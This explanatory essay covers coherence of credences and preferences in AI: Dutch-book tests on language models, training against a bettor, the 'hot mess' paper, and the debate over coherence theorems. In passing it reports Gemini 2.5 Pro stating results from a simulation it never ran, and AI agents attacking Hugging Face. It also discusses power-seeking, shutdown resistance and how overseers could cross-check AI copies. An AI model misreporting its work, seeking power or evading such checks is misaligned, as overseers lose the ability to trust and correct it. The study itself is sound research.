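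A test can instead ignore small deviations. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. A model fails a check if the bettor can guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 when the market's subsidy is $1. For a sentence with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

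−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Gemini's answers about the Democrats add up to 105 per cent and give a profit of about 0.0025, so they pass. Answers of 6 and 99 per cent have the same total but give a profit of about 0.022 and fail, because this measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. The share of answers that count as incoherent therefore depends heavily on the chosen measure and threshold.

Coherence also matters when a model learns from evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein, told the model how likely each class was to produce each measurement, then gave it some results and asked for the new probability of each class. In one case the correct answer was 0.967 for one class and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, and the correct probabilities when it could reason first.

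In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had not run, and gave one class a probability of 0.847 when the right value was about 0.26. With code, it wrote a correct simulation and reached 0.266. The simulation used a million random samples, which was enough because the observed results weren't rare, unlike the lit lamp in the example with 300 switches.

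### The same question in another format

Dragonevskiy tested whether language models give the same statement the same credence in different formats. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. He read each credence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its answer, rather than asking for a number. The formats included yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The study is a single-author preprint, and the models are small by current standards.

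| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across the two formats | Statements with a profit above 0.25 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Within a single format, every median incoherence was below 0.05, the threshold below which Dragonevskiy had decided in advance that incoherence would be too small to matter. Across formats, a bettor can profit by buying a statement in the format where the model's price is low and selling it where the price is high. A profit of 0.25 per dollar staked means that the two credences differ by 50 percentage points. The largest model's inconsistencies were concentrated in comparisons of mountains and rivers, while its answers about capital cities were almost perfectly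 consistent.

Dragonevskiy traces the problem to the way language models learn to predict text. Suppose half the writers of the training text believe a claim and half deny it, and each group tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents in one style, sell it back for 70 cents in the other, and make 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because both probabilities are correct predictions of the text.

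Dragonevskiy argues that a user's choice of language or question format is no evidence about the claim itself, even if style is evidence about who is writing. The differences across formats fit his explanation, but he noticed them after the experiment, which he did not design to test that explanation.

The near-zero profits within a format are also less impressive than they look. Dragonevskiy later measured how close the credences were to 0 or 1 and found that the largest model was almost certain of nearly everything. Like the one-world agent, such a model can look coherent without being well informed. SmolLM3's credences were more sensible, since it was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

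### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy also trained the smallest Qwen model to avoid guaranteed losses to a bettor. The training rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalised the model by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with at most two tickets. In the first experiment, the median profit from a statement and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs the model became coherent but less accurate, and its answers to simple chains of reasoning were no better than chance. Some credences moved to 0.5, and others became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the facts.

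A second experiment added a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Accuracy on new facts was 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the bettor. A later experiment used the squared-error penalty without the bettor to separate the effects of the two.

| Training | Median profit from negation | Mean profit across formats |
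|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The bettor produced all of the improvement across formats, while the accuracy penalty produced part of the improvement on negation. Similar training also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family. When Dragonevskiy tested that model with a wording of negation it had not been trained on, the median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of the model trained without a bettor. The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed. None of four further runs with different penalty strengths collapsed, but four runs are too few to establish that the change prevents collapse.

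The bettor can also be a learning program. Dragonevskiy offered a small neural network eight bets, four of which could guarantee a profit, without revealing which. It learned to place about 75 per cent of its stakes on those four. This is a first step towards finding inconsistencies in ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations in advance, but the network was still given the eight options to choose from.

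Correcting a model's answers afterwards takes less computation than training, but it doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Moving the untrained model's credences to the nearest coherent values raised accuracy on statements and their negations from 53 to 61 per cent. On statements asked in two ways, it lowered accuracy from 50 to 47 per cent. The correction averages the two credences, so if one is on the right side of ½ and the other is further from ½ on the wrong side, both end up on the wrong side.

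### The "hot mess" paper

A widely discussed paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme uses "incoherence" in a different sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

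error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error, and it has little to do with Dutch books. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers about stocks, so they had little variance, but a bettor could still profit from them.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety questionnaires. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same task, where longer attempts were about as successful as shorter ones. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though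 the results were very noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure doesn't support this conclusion, because it ignores how large the error is. A model that almost never fails can have an error-incoherence close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. On the coding measure, for example, a model whose code passes a test in half of its attempts has a bias of 0.5, and variance makes up 50 per cent of its error. If the code passes in nine attempts out of ten, the bias falls to 0.1 but variance rises to 90 per cent of the error, so the model counts as less coherent even though it has become more reliable. The finding about longer attempts at the same task is less open to this objection, because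 longer and shorter attempts had similar success rates.

The same critic argues that in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that the paper hardly allows for a model that deliberately hides its aims. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

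Co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy wording in the paper's blog post and revised it to make clear that the measure is only the share of error due to variance. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

### Capability and action

The Dutch-book tests do not establish that more capable models are more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, released by OpenAI in August 2025. Their rank correlation links coherence to accuracy in forecasting stocks, which is only one kind of capability. They also used a single style of question, and another style might change the ranking. Dragonevskiy's three Qwen models are easier to compare because they belong to one family, but the largest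 was less consistent across formats than the middle one. The clearest evidence that extra computation helps is that Gemma did much better at calculations about proteins when it could reason before answering.

All these tests use small groups of questions whose logical relations the researchers know. Andrews and Sarkar's basic test has four possible outcomes, and their four-day version has only 256, so a computer can find the best Dutch book exactly. A model's incoherence over all the questions it might answer could be much higher, and nobody has a practical way to calculate it.

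The Dutch-book tests also measure a model's answers when it is asked for a probability or a yes or no. A model that trades, writes code or plans a project may never state a probability, and its choices could be more or less coherent than its answers. Reason and colleagues offer one way to study this. They call a model "action coherent" if replacing its current prediction with the average of its expected future predictions would not change its choice. A similar test could compare a language model's probabilities with the decisions it makes as an agent.

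## What intractability does to arguments about advanced AI

Researchers can make today's language models contradict themselves by asking a few related questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that this will stop working on much more capable systems. The piece is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped create.

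The argument covers choices as well as credences. An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted average utility. An agent's choices are coherent in this wider sense if they all maximise expected utility under some single set of credences and utilities.

### Costly inconsistencies and cheap repairs

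Yudkowsky starts by showing how incoherent preferences can lose someone money, using a version of an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose a traveller in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred place. After three rides the traveller is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer.

Another example uses the Allais paradox, a pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences because, if $0 has utility 0, the first implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it has less than 0.9 times.

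Somebody with both preferences will pay to end up where they started. Suppose two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99 and a switch selects the gamble. Setting A wins the person $1 million on 90 to 99, and setting B wins them $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the person pays a cent to move it to B. The first die then shows the tens digit. If it is a 9, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move the switch back. If it is anything else, neither setting wins. In both cases the person would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

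Several kinds of pressure could remove such behaviour. The agent might notice that it is wasting money, its programmers might object, or its training might reward strategies that leave it with more. These pressures can work without anyone knowing a coherence theorem, because they respond to particular losses. Yudkowsky adds that the repair must require only a reasonable amount of computation. He concludes that people should be unable to predict any specific incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. The agent can also find any inconsistency simple enough for people to foresee, and it has a reason to remove any that is large enough to matter.

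### A theorem and a helpful lemma

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any agent with limited computing power. In his example, A is a theorem and B is a lemma, an intermediate result that makes A much easier to prove. A coherent agent can't be more confident of "A and B" than of A. But suppose an agent is asked about A, sees no way to prove it, and answers 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). It is then asked about "A and B". The question makes it think of B, it sees how A might follow, and it answers 0.6.

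The agent receives no new evidence about the outside world between the two answers. Yudkowsky does not consider this a full case of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone, because the agent never holds both opinions at once. If asked about A again, it would presumably give a higher probability.

A bettor could still profit from the delay by buying a $1 ticket on A from the agent for $0.30, then selling the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for $0.60. That guarantees at least $0.30. But the bettor has to know beforehand that thinking about B will make the agent more confident in A. If it might equally well make the agent less confident, buying early is a gamble. So an agent whose opinions change as it thinks can be exploited this way only if someone else can predict which way they will change.

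Yudkowsky suggests two ways to keep a version of the claim. The first is that advanced agents might strictly obey some theory of rationality that allows for uncertainty about logic. He thinks this is plausible but admits that not specifying the theory leaves a large gap in the argument. (Logical induction is a candidate, though it is guaranteed to be coherent only in the limit.) The second, more modest version is that people will be unable to predict any large incoherence in advance, and he thinks practical conclusions should rest on this version.

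### Errors that an observer can predict

In the modest version, an agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict its errors or find it a better strategy. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats estimates and strategies separately. A superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. The AI could use any reasoning that led us to that conclusion to correct its estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to share prices, which are often wrong but rarely in a direction that an ordinary investor can predict.

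When a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Similarly, if an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and we can think of a strategy that would make more than strategy X, we shouldn't predict that it will choose X.

Efficiency is a different property from coherence. An agent that is certain of a single possible world is perfectly coherent, even if anyone who looks outside can see that it is wrong about the weather. A chess program may be incoherent, because it values the same position differently after a longer search, and still never make a mistake that an amateur can identify.

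People who can predict an error also cannot always profit from it. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they could not make money by correcting it, so the executive stayed.

A comment on the same page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that the AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that it would be better than people at predicting its own errors. The bet on secret primes is a counterexample to the second assumption if factoring large numbers remains hard. Whoever chose the primes knows which way the AI's credence of ½ is wrong, and the AI can't work it out. The AI can avoid losing money by refusing to bet with that person, but refusing doesn't make its credence more accurate.

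### Loopholes in the argument

Yudkowsky points out several places where the argument might fail. A training process could produce a very capable agent but reliably leave one kind of incoherence in place. The agent would have to overlook or tolerate it as well, since otherwise it could change itself to remove it. Some incoherence might also be harmless, so that removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing. People could predict such incoherence, but they could not use it to cause anything the agent would regard as a loss.

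The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that if we can't predict any particular incoherence in an agent, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. Yudkowsky says he knows of no relevant case where this fails, but factoring appears to be one. An agent that was fully coherent and certain of the axioms of arithmetic would know the factors of every number, so it could break encryption that depends on factoring being hard. We can't infer that an advanced AI has this ability just because we can't find its inconsistencies.

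The argument probably also fails for some agent designs, because the range of possible minds is so large. There might also be a better theory than probability and expected utility, and an agent that followed it would look incoherent by the old standard. Yudkowsky observes that an advanced agent can't literally use probability theory and decision theory, so anything like them that it does use must be a bounded substitute.

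Finally, the agent has to be highly optimised, which is not the same as being powerful. The argument would not apply to a powerful system that somebody built by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevented from improving itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky has elsewhere estimated a 75 per cent probability that any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure. He also warns against making coherence a "load bearing" premise of a plan for safe AI, unless the plan has other safeguards.

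### Full coherence and resistance to people

The argument can seem to support three claims: that an advanced AI will be fully coherent, that people won't be able to exploit it, and that it will act as if it were maximising one utility function.

Intractability rules out full coherence in rich domains. The impossibility result for arithmetic holds no matter how advanced the AI is, and the limits on learning from evidence also hold if P differs from NP. Faster hardware helps little if a method has to check every world, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more basic sentences in the same time.

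Intractability does not undermine the claim that people will be unable to exploit the AI, because finding an inconsistency can be as hard for a bettor as avoiding it is for the AI. An AI with much more computing power than the people it deals with can usually check for the same inconsistencies before they do. The exceptions are questions built around an answer the bettor already knows, like the one about the secret primes.

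Bets that win without a proof are less of a threat than they seem. In the graph-colouring example, an AI that considers all the tickets together can easily see that it can at best break even, so it can refuse the offer without knowing whether the graph has a 3-colouring. It would be at risk only if it judged each ticket separately.

An AI can therefore be incoherent without human bettors being able to exploit it. But an AI that can't be exploited doesn't necessarily act as if it were maximising one utility function. For example, traders can't exploit an AI that refuses every trade, but we can infer almost nothing about its preferences from those refusals.

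### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that no theorem leads from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. The best-known candidate is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent's preferences fit some utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

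- completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery;
- continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

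This theorem is not about losses or exploitation. The Dutch Book theorem is, but it constrains only credences, so an agent could satisfy it and still have cyclic preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose somebody has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences. No single utility function can represent those preferences, because it would have to rank one item above the other or give them equal utility.

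A trader can try to exploit the gap. The owner of the egg has no objection to swapping it for the album, or to then swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar, but the two swaps together lose them a dollar. They can avoid this loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, once they have given up the egg, they keep the album. They didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, so the rule doesn't make them give up anything they prefer.

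Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Such an agent goes on to a second choice only if something there is no worse than what it is giving up. Suppose it has given up A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A but allows C, although the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so the rule must forbid C too, which contradicts the assumption that it allows C.

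John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, had suggested that an agent trade only for something strictly better. This rule also prevents the loss of a dollar, but the agent can miss a gain. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap because the album isn't strictly better than the egg, and so it would not get the dollar.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published arguments of this kind for all four conditions in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity presuppose completeness. His stronger argument for completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and nothing obvious would stop an advanced AI from doing so.

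Looking ahead can itself be intractable. A series of 300 yes-or-no trades has 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices. An agent that can't examine them all might give up one option and then find that everything left is worse. Thornley attributes such losses to limited knowledge or reasoning, which need not mean that the agent's preferences are defective. This answer defends incomplete preferences, but an agent that has them can still suffer some losses in practice.

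In the comments, a defender of the coherence arguments replied that completeness seems reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI without it. They added that an AI might depart from expected utility only in one trivial situation that never arises, in which case no utility function would strictly fit it but nobody would notice. Thornley answered that he was attacking even the weak claim that any agent that departs from expected utility will choose a worse strategy in at least one situation. The theorems don't settle how closely a real AI would resemble a utility maximiser, because that also depends on how the AI was made.

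### A utility function for any behaviour

Even a proof that an AI maximises expected utility would tell us little about what it will do. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding a utility function to fit any agent. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

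The agent gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Neither pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah accepts that people won't notice exploitable mistakes in an agent much smarter than they are, but he denies that we can infer from this whether the agent has goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

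Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in 2019 what it would mean for observed behaviour to be coherent. If an agent's preferences concern the state of the world at one moment, the taxi rides are incoherent, because the traveller pays to return to the same place. But many reasonable goals don't concern a single moment. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the final year might not show whether they succeeded.

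If preferences concern whole histories, such goals are allowed, but any sequence of actions is then coherent, because the traveller may like going round in circles. Ngo adds that nobody returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller comes back older and with new memories. Uncertainty weakens the test further, because for any limited record of actions, some strange set of starting beliefs will justify it. He recommends giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and talking openly about goal-directedness, even though that notion is partly subjective.

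According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales rejects all three claims in a simple argument that advanced AI will be predictable: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what such maximisers do. Intractability gives an independent reason to doubt that an AI will always avoid exploitation. Checking for inconsistencies takes computation, and an AI might reasonably accept an occasional small loss to save computation.

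### What training adds

Defenders of the coherence argument say that objections about twitching robots and circular journeys leave out how AI systems are produced. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments still describe a pressure towards goals, even if they don't prove that every intelligent agent has them. Another reply is to ignore differences between histories that wouldn't affect training or competition. Nobody selects agents for twitching in one random pattern rather than another. If all those patterns count as the same outcome, no utility function can rank the robot's own pattern above the others, and Shah's recipe no longer works for it.

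A more recent defence appeals to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores given to its actions. If the scores depend on later results, training will penalise strategies that go round in circles, so a preference for circular histories is unlikely to survive. The example given is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which kept working towards a result over many steps.

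Critics can accept this and still say the conclusion comes from how companies train their models, not from a coherence theorem. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. The remaining disagreement is about how completely training removes other kinds of preference, such as a preference for acting honestly regardless of the result.

Yudkowsky's best answer to the problem of limited computing is an analogy with arithmetic. *Agency and Coherence* quotes him as saying that a person doing a long calculation checks only one step at a time, yet the result is correct because each step is. In the same way, training could make many small parts of an agent consistent with their neighbours, so that the whole approximates a coherent agent, even though no physical system could be one. The analogy is good for deductions from premises that are certain but weaker for credences, because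 every small group of credences can be coherent even when the full set is badly incoherent.

### The adversary's tools

An AI's environment affects how much pressure it is under to be coherent. *Agency and Coherence* compares agents that face only inanimate nature with agents that face one another. In nature, an inconsistent agent loses only when it happens to meet a situation where its inconsistency is harmful. Other agents look for such situations because they can gain from its mistakes. Most machine-learning models train alone, so they are under less pressure to be coherent, though enough training might have the same effect as facing other agents.

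Speed can also matter more than consistency. In a comment on the post, one hypothetical agent never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time per step, while another makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes 0.99 units per step. The faster agent always finishes first, and on tasks of up to 68 steps it is more likely than not to make no mistakes, since 0.99⁶⁸ is just over ½. The calculation changes if an opponent can exploit the errors.

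A claim that nobody can exploit an AI should therefore specify the adversary's tools. An AI might be safe from anyone working by hand but not from someone with a linear-programming solver. Even an AI that is safe from both might be exploited by another AI, such as a later version of itself or a copy with a hundred times as long to think. To stay safe, an AI that resists every adversary it faces today must also out-compute new ones or refuse to deal with them.

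Overseers may also have an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. They can ask separate copies of an AI related questions, prevent the copies from communicating and compare the answers. In the example of the theorem and the lemma, they could ask one copy about A and another about "A and B". An AI that notices every inconsistency within a conversation might still fail this test. The copies would agree more reliably if they all calculated their answers from the same stored distribution, but this would restrict what they could learn from each conversation.

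### Testing and oversight

Comparing answers in this way could reveal errors that matter for safety. Suppose an AI reviews 100 changes to a program and gives each a probability of 0.001 of causing serious harm. Its probability that at least one of them will cause serious harm should be at most 0.1. If a separate copy is asked for that probability and answers 0.3, the overseers can tell by addition alone that at least one of these numbers is wrong, although not which.

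In this case, spreading the correction for incoherence over all 101 answers changes each by only about 0.002, so a test that ignored anything below 0.01 would pass the AI. Yet its two estimates of the overall danger differ by at least a factor of three. A low average degree of incoherence is therefore poor evidence that a system's estimates are safe to rely on. Perfect coherence would also prove little, since an AI can be consistently mistaken or dishonest.

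Overseers will probably use other AI systems to look for inconsistencies that people can't find. They may be unable to verify what those systems report, because there may be no short proof that a Dutch book wins. They would then have to accept some risk or trust the AI that found it. A small group of contradictory answers is easier to verify, because people can check the answers directly.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to base a safety plan on an advanced AI making a predictable, foolish mistake. If people can describe the mistake in advance, training or the AI itself may remove it. But a plan also shouldn't assume that the AI sees every consequence of what it knows. It might not notice that two of its instructions conflict, or that a program it wrote has a flaw, even when this follows logically from information it already has.

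### Dangers that don't depend on coherence

Most reasons to worry about advanced AI need much less than full coherence. In a comment on Arbital's entry about efficiency, a critic observes that people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that safety remains the same kind of problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. He thinks efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects that interest researchers but necessary for almost none of them. Companies, for example, make mistakes that outsiders can predict, but are still powerful enough to do harm.

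The argument that AI systems will seek power has a similar structure. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many goals, so an AI with almost any long-term goal has some reason to acquire them. A 2024 review that Bales co-wrote, described on PhilPeople, presents this conclusion as depending on certain assumptions. The AI has to care about outcomes and be able to plan for them. It doesn't need coherent credences about the digits of π, and it can be inconsistent about many practical matters too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be fully coherent to do so. Accidents and deliberate misuse require even less of the AI, and an inconsistent system may be more prone to accidents than a consistent one.

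Coherence does matter to a stronger argument about what designers can achieve. If every sufficiently intelligent AI had to maximise some utility function, the only way to make one safe would be to give it the right function. Shah and Thornley both dispute this argument. Shah's recipe shows that requiring an AI to maximise a utility function excludes no behaviour when utilities can depend on whole histories. Thornley denies that an AI has to maximise a utility function to avoid being exploited, and has since proposed giving AIs incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down.

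Such an AI would have to keep the gaps in its preferences through training and any later attempts to improve itself. Arbital describes an intentionally incoherent design as possible, but difficult for this reason. Thornley's rule reduces this difficulty for incomplete preferences, because an agent that follows it would not reduce its losses to traders by filling the gaps. Training might still fill them for other reasons, for instance by rewarding one of two options that the designers wanted the AI to leave unranked.
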